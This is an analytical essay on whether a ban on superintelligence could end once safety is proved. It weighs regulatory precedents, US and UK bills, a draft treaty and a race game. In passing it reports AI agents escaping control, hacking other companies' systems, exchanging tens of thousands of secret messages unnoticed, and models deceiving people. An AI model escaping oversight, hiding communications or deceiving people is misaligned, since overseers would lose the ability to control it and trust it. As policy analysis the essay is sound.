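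Both of these checks became narrower or faster in 2026. Hearings had often taken years, but Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the agency now aims to finish most of them in about a year. They will start before its staff finish their technical review. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the expert committee will concentrate on novel and safety-significant questions, which should help the agency meet deadlines set by presidential order.

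The hearing rule doesn't change the licensing standard, and a lighter review may be sensible for a reactor much like the last one. It wouldn't save much time on the first superintelligence, which would be new in almost every respect. But a government that wants a technology sooner can evidently shorten the time for scrutiny without changing the burden of proof.

### Chemicals

"No data, no market" is the title of an article in REACH, the European Union's 2006 regulation on chemicals. Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency, and larger quantities require more data. The agency first checks only that the file is complete, not whether the data are good, whereas American regulators review the data before approving a drug. A company may generally start production three weeks after filing unless the agency objects. The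 agency later examines a sample of at least a fifth of the files.

If the data are inconclusive, the authorities can demand more, but to restrict a registered chemical they generally have to show that its risk is unacceptable. (For substances on a list of the most dangerous ones, users must instead apply for permission and justify it.) REACH therefore splits the burden of proof. Companies have to produce the evidence, but if it is inconclusive, the authorities usually can't restrict the chemical.

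A presumption of danger requires companies to submit evidence of safety and someone with the power to stop them if that evidence falls short. An AI law modelled on REACH would give outsiders a great deal of information they now lack, but a company could comply with it in full and still build a superintelligence that nobody knew how to control.

### DNA, viruses and colliders

Drug companies and reactor builders want to sell a product. Scientists have also stopped, or had to defend, research that might itself be dangerous, and those cases are closer to what the Statement's signatories have in mind.

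In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, but the group worried, for example, about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in the human gut. Researchers complied, and in February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable containment. Experiments that seemed riskier required more secure laboratories, and some also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

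The US National Institutes of Health turned this into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence came in. In one test, researchers in a high-security laboratory put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus.

The recombinant DNA case is probably the best precedent for a restriction that ends on evidence, and it shows an easier way to write the condition for ending one. Biologists had to show only that a given experiment was safe enough behind a given barrier, not that recombinant DNA was safe in general. Each result helped to decide how strong the next barrier should be. Companies could likewise study stronger AI systems only under stronger containment. But unlike bacteria, a superintelligence might try to escape. The mouse experiment was also safe to run even if the fear behind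 it was justified, and nobody has designed an equivalent test of whether a superintelligence would take power.

In October 2014 the US government stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more deadly. It commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and took advice from a board of experts. When it lifted the pause in December 2017, nobody had shown that the experiments were safe, but the government had set up a panel to weigh each proposal separately.

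It did not disclose the panel's members or reasoning, and in 2019 two prominent critics, Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, complained in the *Washington Post* that outsiders had no way to judge its decisions. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind. The pause is a fair model for AI in that it applied to research rather than a product. But it covered only federal money, and the companies that want to build superintelligence have plenty of their own money.

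Neither pause became permanent, which is some evidence against Bostrom's fear. The evidence is weak because both pauses covered a narrow set of experiments, and many people with influence over the decision wanted the work to resume.

Particle physicists kept working but published their reasons for thinking the work safe. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a new collider in 2000, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to examine whether it might destroy the Earth. CERN, which runs the Large Hadron Collider, published safety reports in 2003 and 2008, and a committee of outside physicists reviewed the 2008 report. The laboratories had largely chosen their own judges, and the people who might have found a danger were colleagues of those who wanted to switch the machine on. The physicist Francesco Calogero suggested in 2000 that a laboratory should appoint a second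 team to try to prove the experiment dangerous.

Publication made up for much of this, because any competent physicist could check the argument with pen and paper. An outsider reading an AI company's safety report would need access to the model to check its claims.

### The party that holds the information

The legal argument for putting the burden on developers comes largely from a case about nuclear tests. In August 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a 1974 case and stop France from exploding bombs under two Pacific atolls, at least until France had assessed the environmental effects. The court dismissed the request. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (Koroma, 1995) quotes the court's finding that the request did not meet the conditions the 1974 judgment had set for reopening the case.

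Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented in an opinion published by the International Court of Justice (1995). He pointed out that a country complaining of irreversible damage may be unable to prove its case, because the country causing the damage holds most of the necessary information. France had allowed only three limited investigations of Mururoa atoll, and none of Fangataufa, where it had set off the larger explosions. One team reported fissures in Mururoa's limestone and ground that had sunk by about a metre. France replied that the tests were safe and that Mururoa was less radioactive than Paris. Weeramantry thought that if this was true, a proper assessment would confirm it and New Zealand's claim would fail.

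He concluded that once a danger is "within the bounds of reasonable possibility", the burden of proof moves to those who say the activity is safe. But he didn't rely on this. He put the burden on New Zealand in the ordinary way and found that it had made a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to need an answer.

France finished its tests in January 1996 and then invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to organise a study of the atolls. The study, published in 1998, predicted that the radiation would have no detectable effects on anyone's health. The fears may well have been exaggerated, but outsiders could check this only after France let them in, when the tests were already over.

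Druzin and colleagues apply Weeramantry's argument to AI. They think it logical to make developers prove safety, since developers should fully understand the threat their products pose before putting them on the market. They concede that reversing the burden of proof doesn't yet have enough international support. They also cite the court's 2010 judgment in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, which held that a precautionary approach may help in interpreting a treaty but doesn't necessarily reverse the burden. The argument is therefore weak as a statement of current law, since it rests on a dissent and a later majority went against it.

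Weeramantry's opinion is useful mainly for its reasoning. AI companies decide who may examine their models, much as France decided who could visit its nuclear test atolls, and critics can use only what the companies release. Weeramantry also asked for some evidence of danger first, much as the precautionary principle requires a realistic threat.

But France could have found out what its bombs were doing to the rock. An AI company could open every file to outsiders and still be unable to tell them how a superintelligence would behave, because nobody knows. Weeramantry's argument strongly supports making developers let examiners in, and holding it against them if they refuse. It gives weaker support for stopping a developer who has disclosed everything, and the case for doing that has to rest on the harm being irreversible.

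### What "publicly" would require

Most advocates of the rule want companies to do more than satisfy a regulator in private, and the FDA's experience suggests they are right. A 2015 analysis by the agency, reported in HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Publishes 200 Complete Response Letters* (2025), compared its letters rejecting drugs with the companies' public statements. The companies left out 85 per cent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the agency asked for a new trial, they did not mention it 40 per cent of the time.

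In September 2025 the FDA promised to publish such letters promptly. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026), the agency suspended the practice in April 2026, after a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned for more involvement by companies and full redaction of confidential material. The agency released another 14 letters in July, days after confirming the suspension. A duty to publish would be more secure in law than in policy, because officials can suspend a policy.

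To judge an AI model, outside examiners need access to it as well as the company's published reasoning. They would want to use the model without its usual safeguards, look at its internal activity and training records, train it further to see what it could learn to do, and design their own tests. They would also need the right to publish findings the company disliked.

Security limits how much of the evidence the public could see. If a company published the weights of a dangerous model, anyone could run it. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a virus could help somebody make one. Publishing a test could also make it less reliable, because companies train models on text from the internet and the test may end up in the next model's training data.

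A government could still publish the standard, the developer's main argument, the assumptions behind it and the number of tests the system failed. It could also name the examiners, disclose who paid them and publish any dissenting opinions, while letting vetted examiners see the rest. The public would then rely on the examiners' honesty, so the company shouldn't pick them.

#### Practice in 2026

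AI companies still mostly judge their own safety evidence. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were candid about the limits of their methods, but the companies chose what to test and what to publish, and they did not have to satisfy any outsider before going ahead.

Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may be hired before there are standards to check against.

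Auditors will also depend on fees from the companies they audit. The FDA is partly funded this way too. Drug companies have paid for its reviews since 1992, and Meadows reports that the money allowed it to increase its reviewing staff by 60 per cent. But an AI company that dislikes an auditor's decision can hire a different auditor, whereas a drug company can't take its application to a different US regulator.

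Illinois has gone further than the White House by making audits compulsory. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes the new law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028. But the audits examine a company once a year, and it can train several systems in that time, each of which would need its own decision under a licensing scheme.

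The federal government has its own testing arrangement. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Some details of the tests may be worth protecting, but if the standard is also secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes some of what it learns from testing models before release, but it has no power to block a release.

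These arrangements all apply to companies and models that already exist, and none requires a developer to satisfy anyone before it starts building a superintelligence.

### The public as a second judge

The Statement would keep the prohibition in place until there is also "strong public buy-in". Public support for the prohibition seems strong at the moment. thezvi cites a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 per cent agreed with the Statement's position and 5 per cent supported the status quo. The 64 per cent combines people who wanted no superhuman AI until somebody proves it safe and controllable with people who never wanted it at all. A proof of safety might win over the first group but probably not the second, so the figure doesn't show how many people evidence could persuade. The institute also campaigns for the policy it was asking about.

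Pollsters without that interest have found similar worries, though they asked different questions. In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Someone could think AI is developing too fast and still oppose a ban. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That poll measured how common the fear is, but not how much people would give up because of it. A better question for the Statement's purposes would describe a system, state its benefits and risk, and ask whether people would accept it.

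The Statement requires both scientific consensus and public approval before the ban is lifted, so the public could only refuse a system that scientists had already accepted. Public approval alone would be a poor test of safety, because a majority can't make an unsafe system controllable and most voters won't have read a safety case. Refusing a safe system could lead to many deaths, but how to weigh those lives against the risk is a value judgement.

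One of Mowshowitz's readers raised a more practical objection, asking whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two criteria. The reader argued that new technologies always set off a moral panic, so the criteria are an excuse for stopping AI more or less forever. But a technology can have broad support even if some people panic about it, and people who bought cars and telephones were giving a kind of consent. They could do so one at a time, though, after seeing what their neighbours' cars were like. With superintelligence, people would have to agree in advance and all together, which is a much harder test, and the Statement doesn't specify whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature would count as passing it.

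Companies could also try to create public buy-in themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company needed "to sell the public on AGI", or people would get angry and stop it from building the technology. A favourable poll after a year of advertising would be weak evidence that the public had given informed consent.

Asking a panel of ordinary people to study a technical dispute is a better way to consult the public than an opinion poll. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by Harvard's plans for recombinant DNA research, imposed a local moratorium and appointed a panel of residents, most of them not scientists, to investigate. The panel questioned researchers on both sides for months, then recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards, which the council made law in February 1977.

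Cambridge could decide for itself because its residents would have been the first to suffer from an accident. A superintelligence would endanger people in every country, and their views of AI differ. The 32-country Ipsos survey *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. If buy-in means only the American public's agreement, most of the people at risk have no say, but nobody has yet proposed a way to ask the whole world.

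## What do the bills and draft treaties require?

No country had banned superintelligence by December 2026, but lawmakers in the United States and Britain had introduced bills to do so. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Alex Sobel introduced the British bill the same month. The campaign group ControlAI's May 2026 draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, sets out offences, inspections and penalties in 42 clauses.

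Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would halt the most advanced AI work worldwide. In March, Sanders introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed certain laws.

| | Which systems | What must stop | Who judges | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US superintelligence bill | Superintelligence, and any system with one of six "precursor" traits | Development and use | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Repeal |
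| The same bill's pause | Models trained on at least 10²⁵ operations | Development | The same department | The department has staff and rules |
| US data-centre bill | Large AI data centres | Building and upgrading | Congress | New laws on safety, jobs and energy |
| British bill (ControlAI's draft) | AI able to defeat or evade the state's authorities, and its precursors | Development, use and automated AI research | The Home Secretary and the courts | Repeal |
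| Draft treaty | Models trained on more than 10²⁴ operations | Training and some research | An executive council that includes the US and China | The council finds that development is safe |

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that ends once scientists and the public are satisfied. Only the draft treaty comes close to including such a condition. Neither bill to ban superintelligence has a clause lifting the ban if the technology is proved safe.

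### Which systems do they cover?

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

The summary that Sanders and Casar released three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader. It included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so, whereas the later wording covers only systems that do better than people. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If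 he was right, the summary's wording would have banned a product that people could already use.

As Stan reports it, the definition doesn't specify which people a system must outperform. A system that beats the average adult at most tasks is far weaker than one that beats the best specialist in every field, which is what most researchers mean by superintelligence. The word is also becoming less precise in American politics. President Trump said in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

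ControlAI's draft covers any AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition doesn't compare AI with human intelligence, so a program that was good only at mathematics would be legal, however far it surpassed human mathematicians. The definition has the advantage of directly targeting loss of control.

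The definition could also cover systems well short of superintelligence. Criminals already use software to evade the police. An AI hacking tool that did so and damaged a power grid might meet the definition even if it could do little else. At the other extreme, nobody could safely test whether a system was able to defeat an army.

#### Precursors

A regulator might recognise superintelligence under either definition only after somebody had built it, so both bills also restrict precursors. Sanders and Casar define a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Their list of six includes the ability to:

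- automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- get round restrictions to hack into computers;
- help somebody design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

ControlAI's draft lists three kinds of precursor. "Resources" are inputs such as computing power. "Skills" are abilities that suggest a system is nearing superintelligence, and the draft names hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. "Accelerants" are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build, and the only one it names is automated AI research. The Home Secretary could add to all three lists.

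A skill counts only if the system can use it independently, meaning people do no more than supply resources or carry out its instructions. A chatbot that helps a human hacker would not count as having the hacking skill, but an agent that chose its own targets and broke in would.

#### Computing power

The temporary pause in Sanders and Casar's US bill applies to "advanced" AI, defined as any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor it above 10²². A new training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would violate the treaty but fall below the bill's threshold.

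Better algorithms make any limit on computing power less effective over time, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research and chips as well as training. Sanders and Casar rely more on their list of traits, which applies to systems of any size.

ControlAI's draft sets no numerical limit on computing power. The Home Secretary would designate major suppliers, who would keep a register of their customers, how much each one used and, as far as the suppliers knew, what for. This fits Leahy and Alfour's view that a country acting alone should ban superintelligence first and limit computing power later.

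### Would the American bill outlaw today's AI?

In November 2026, Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that, by the sponsors' own account, the leading companies already have AI that the bill would ban. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of the six traits, and deployment includes use only inside a company. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers.

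Schlangen admits that people could argue about what counts as "greatly" accelerating research. A day before Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Whether this counts as greatly accelerating research is a matter of opinion, but a system that automates research has the trait either way.

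The objection seems correct, and the trait of deception strengthens it. Deception was one of the ten known failures that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers tried to reduce, so at least some existing models can deceive people. A court might read these traits more narrowly than Schlangen does, but a company couldn't count on that.

Under the bill, a company would need a charter from the new department to build or sell advanced AI after the pause. But if nearly every advanced system has at least one forbidden trait, the department will have very little to license. Companies might remove the traits first, and according to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. However, skill at AI research depends largely on skill at programming and mathematics, so removing it could make a model much less useful for everything else.

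Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. Small, specialised systems could continue, so this is a fair answer to critics who describe the bill as the end of AI, but it doesn't address Schlangen's argument, which is about the leading companies' general models.

The sponsors could give a better answer, that they mean to cover present systems. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cites acknowledgments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that summer that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. It also cites an incident in July, when more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. The company took nearly two weeks to notice. If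 the sponsors think companies are already losing control of their models, they have little reason to exempt those models.

But advocates who make this argument can't also promise that a ban wouldn't affect ordinary AI. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objected that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. This objection to the Statement is weak if general models short of superintelligence can deliver most of those benefits, but it is much stronger against a bill that would ban many of those models too.

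#### Limiting improvement instead

ControlAI's draft mostly avoids outlawing existing models because its rules on skills apply to improving them. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions that developers must take to avoid making a system materially better at hacking, manipulation, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology. Developers would have to filter relevant material out of the training data, avoid rewarding those skills in training, and look for harmless abilities that could improve a forbidden one.

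That last duty could be very restrictive. A model that gets better at programming usually also gets better at finding security flaws, so a company might have to stop improving the model's programming ability. People could keep using today's general models, but the company might never be able to sell a much better one.

The draft is stricter about automated AI research, which it would make a crime in itself. Its definition is more exact than the American one. Under it, AI has too much autonomy if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. A company could still have AI write its code, as long as its engineers approved the plan before each stage.

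Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, which devised and tested their own training methods, would probably cross that line, even though their purpose was to make AI safer. The draft has no exemption for safety research, and it binds the Crown, so the government's AI Security Institute couldn't do such work either. This is the kind of effect on research that Dean Ball feared from a ban. An exemption for safety research would help, but building automated safety researchers also gives developers practice at automating AI research in general.

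### From the building site to prison

The data-centre bill would apply at the earliest stage, before a company has built a new site for training models. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has the high-power racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Companies could still train models in their existing data centres, so the bill would slow work on superintelligence but not forbid it.

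According to Roll Call, the superintelligence bill would require companies to submit a plan to the new department before developing advanced AI, and to get final approval before releasing the system to the public. Aguirre's scheme has two similar checks.

ControlAI's draft would make it an offence to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligence, or to help someone else develop one, whether intentionally or by recklessly disregarding the risk. A court would presume that a substantial risk existed if the work had produced a material improvement in one of the listed skills. This shifts part of the burden of proof onto developers, but only on whether their work could lead to superintelligence. The draft treats superintelligence as dangerous by definition, so nobody would argue in court about whether it is dangerous.

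A developer accused of intentionally working towards superintelligence couldn't argue in its defence that the work was meant to bring benefits or followed a voluntary safety code. Casar also objected to voluntary codes, saying that relying on commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office lists some of those commitments. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if a system went beyond what they could operate safely. Each promise resembled the conditional prohibition, except that the company itself would decide whether the condition had been met. The sponsors say none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises.

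Both bills carry heavy penalties. Under the American bill, a person could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forcing it to dissolve. Under the British bill, a person could get a life sentence, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also order the destruction of the system's weights, training data and code, except anything needed as evidence.

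Penalties like these make vague definitions a bigger problem. Schlangen points out that the American criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an engineer could be prosecuted without meaning to build anything forbidden. ControlAI's draft would give individuals a defence if they could show that they didn't intend to take part, couldn't reasonably have known that they were taking part, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. It would also reduce the risk of prosecution for people who took the prescribed precautions and reported an accident themselves, which should encourage developers to disclose the failures that regulators most need to hear about.

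### Who would judge, and by what standard?

Sanders and Casar would leave the standard of proof for advanced AI to the new department, with a board of experts to advise it. Depending on how strict it was, the department could demand a safety case with independent examiners or approve whatever companies submitted. The department would be part of the cabinet, so a president who wanted faster AI development could appoint a head who agreed.

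The data-centre bill gives slightly more guidance. Construction could not resume until Congress required federal approval of AI products, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". Drug law also uses the phrase "safe and effective", but effectiveness is much easier to define for a drug than for a general AI system. The bill sets no limit on acceptable risk.

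ControlAI's draft would require the government to justify its precautions. Before the Home Secretary could set rules on the listed skills, Parliament would have to receive a statement explaining what dangers the rules address, how each precaution is supposed to work, why the precautions together give reasonable assurance, and why they restrict no more than necessary. The Home Secretary would have to review this statement at least every six months. The Home Secretary could therefore loosen or tighten the rules on precursors in response to evidence, but could not loosen the ban on superintelligence.

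British inspectors could test any AI system belonging to a company they had grounds to inspect, and could forbid the company from watching the tests or keeping a record of them. This secrecy would be a good safeguard against the misleading test scores that Kutasov and colleagues warned about. Secret tests may be the best way to find out whether a system is safe, but the government could publish only general conclusions, so the public would have to trust the inspectors.

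### Could proof of safety end the ban?

Suppose a company produced evidence that convinced nearly every AI researcher that it could build a superintelligence and keep it under human control.

The American superintelligence bill would make building superintelligence a crime, and its charter system would apply only to AI below that level. The bill's pause on advanced AI would end once the department is fully staffed and has clear rules, even if nobody has learned how to control more capable systems. The ban on superintelligence could continue even after researchers had solved that problem.

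The company's evidence wouldn't end the data-centre moratorium either. The bill's findings quote the Statement's call for scientific consensus, but the bill sets different conditions for ending the moratorium. Congress would also have to pass laws to prevent job losses, share AI companies' wealth with the public, keep electricity bills from rising and give local communities a veto over new data centres, and then expressly end the moratorium. None of these policies depends on whether AI is controllable.

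The British draft bill defines superintelligence by what a system *can* do to the state's authorities. If a company proved that its system was controllable, meaning that it couldn't overpower or evade the authorities, the system wouldn't count as a superintelligence, however intelligent it was. Proof of alignment, meaning that the system wouldn't harm anyone, would make no legal difference because the system would still have the ability.

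The definition is hard to apply to a system that could defeat the authorities if it weren't for the safeguards around it. A developer whose safety case relied on control would argue that the safeguards stop the system from doing so, and a court would have to decide whether it still had the forbidden ability. Under the draft, a court deciding whether someone was reckless would give no credit for precautions meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent one from existing. Even a system outside the definition would be subject to the rules on precursors, so its developers would have had trouble building it lawfully.

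The company's evidence could matter a great deal under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The treaty would postpone superintelligence until developers had adequate ways of preventing the danger, which its drafters think could take decades. It leaves the executive council a lot of discretion, but it is the only one of these texts under which better safety evidence is itself a reason to lift the ban.

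"Permanent" is slightly misleading for an Act of Congress or Parliament, because a later legislature can repeal it. More importantly, a conditional prohibition would require a regulator to respond to sufficient evidence, whereas the two bills would require the company to persuade a legislature, which would be free to ignore the evidence. The bills do give elected representatives a say, much as the Statement's demand for public support would, but they set no standard of proof and don't require the legislature to look at the evidence. They also make Bostrom's "permaban" more likely, since nothing prompts the legislature to reconsider.

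Legislators may leave out a way to end the ban because it is hard to draft. Nobody has yet written a safety test that a superintelligence could pass, and a weak test would let companies end the ban too easily. Instead of choosing a test now, legislators could require an independent body to report every few years on whether an adequate one exists, and Congress would at least have to respond.

#### A long pause without a permanent ban

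The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, opposes the American bill mainly because it is permanent. On the day the sponsors announced it, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that there was a lot to like but that the proposal "clearly goes too far". He rejects a ban that is both permanent and unilateral, but he could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, until people had much better ideas about regulation and alignment. He also wants an AI agency, as he told the US Senate in 2023.

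Marcus wrote this before the sponsors published the bill's text, but the final text still makes the ban permanent. His view is closer to the Statement than the bill is, because his pause would end when knowledge improved. A pause would also be easier to defend to people who hope superintelligence will cure diseases, since they would have to accept only a delay.

His objection to acting alone is weaker against the introduced bill, which would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Sanders has also urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping. But the American ban would begin before any international agreement, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without one.

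Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the bill's sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

Casar may be moving towards a narrower and more conditional law. In an interview released in November, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republican support. He said the country couldn't let self-improvement go ahead unchecked "until we have better control on the situation". A bill with that clause would have the condition that his first bill lacks. But when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he referred to the September bill. Schlangen notes that this bill uses "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. A narrow bill would need a definition, and ControlAI's test of whether a person approved each stage would be a reasonable starting point.

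### Laws that require only disclosure

The AI laws that American states have passed are much milder. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million.

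These laws put part of the burden of producing evidence on developers by requiring them to explain how they manage the danger. But a company can start work without anyone approving its explanation. If the explanation is weak, journalists and customers can criticise it, and a legislature can pass a stronger law.

Disclosure requirements have advantages that the two bills lack. Legislators can write them without defining superintelligence, and an error in them does limited damage. A company would lose some time filing an unnecessary report, but could lose everything it spent on a model it was wrongly required to destroy. Incident reports could also give a future regulator some of the evidence needed to write a sensible standard.

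Disclosure protects against superintelligence, though, only if a warning comes in time and somebody has the power to act on it. In either state, a developer could publicly admit that it doesn't know how to control its next system and then lawfully build it.

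## Would the rule hold while companies and states compete?

If an American law forbade a developer to build a superintelligent system, a developer in another country could still build one. A country that presumes superintelligence is dangerous stops its own companies, which may be the more careful ones, and leaves the work to the developers least worried about the danger.

Suppose a careful country has an 80 per cent chance of beating a careless rival to superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the careful country wins and 30 per cent if the rival does, so the overall risk is 14 per cent. If the careful country halts and the rival carries on, the risk rises to 30 per cent. But the rival may be careless only because it has a competitor close behind. If it took more time once the competitor stopped, and its own risk fell below 14 per cent, the halt would make everyone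 safer.

A government can remove the competitive pressure among its own companies by stopping them all at once, but nobody has that authority over governments. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down together, which they said the world lacks.

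### The race as a game

Suppose two countries each choose whether to halt or race to build superintelligence, with invented numbers for the outcomes. If both halt, each keeps what it has, which counts as 0. Winning the race with a superintelligence that stays under control counts as 10, and seeing the rival win counts as −10. A catastrophe counts as −100 for both countries, whichever of them causes it. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses cancel out on average and only the risk of catastrophe affects the expected result. At first, that risk is set to be the same whether one country races or both do.

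The table gives one country's average result for two beliefs about the chance of catastrophe.

| | 2% danger, rival halts | 2% danger, rival races | 20% danger, rival halts | 20% danger, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | −11.8 | 0 | −28 |
| Race | 7.8 | −2 | −12 | −20 |

At 2 per cent, racing is better for each country whatever its rival does. Both race and end up with −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty without penalties would fail because each country would gain by cheating even if it were certain the other would comply.

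At 20 per cent, a country does best to halt if its rival halts, so mutual restraint is stable without penalties. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race loses less by racing too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts.

If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, mutual restraint is stable when

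100*p* > 10(1 − *p*)

which holds when *p* is above about 9 per cent. The cut-off depends on the payoffs. For a government that thinks a catastrophe would be only as bad as victory would be good, it is 50 per cent, and for one that thinks a catastrophe a hundred times worse, it is about 1 per cent.

Above the cut-off, a government should halt only if it trusts its rival to halt too. With these payoffs, a government that puts the danger at 10 per cent needs to be at least 90 per cent sure of its rival. At 20 per cent danger it needs to be 40 per cent sure, and at 50 per cent danger only 10 per cent sure. Inspections therefore matter most to governments that think the danger is real but moderate. For a government that puts the danger at 2 per cent, inspections have to come with penalties. A sanction of 10 would cancel the 7.8 it gains by racing alone only if cheats were caught at least 78 per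 cent of the time.

Governments may also disagree about the danger, so convincing one of them is not enough. If one puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the other at 2 per cent, the second will race to build superintelligence, and the first will expect this and race too.

A country may still be right to stop alone if a second competitor would make the race more dangerous, for example because both sides would then cut corners. If the rival alone poses a 20 per cent danger, joining the race is a mistake if it raises the danger by more than eight percentage points. If the rival alone poses a 90 per cent danger, a rise of one point is enough to make joining a mistake, because winning is worth very little to a country that expects the winner to lose control.

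### How much time would a halt buy?

The game also leaves out time. A country that is ahead can stop for a while and still be ahead.

Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, accept the race objection. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years, until the next closest developer caught up. These estimates cover only the time rivals would need to catch up, and nobody knows how much further they would then have to go to reach superintelligence.

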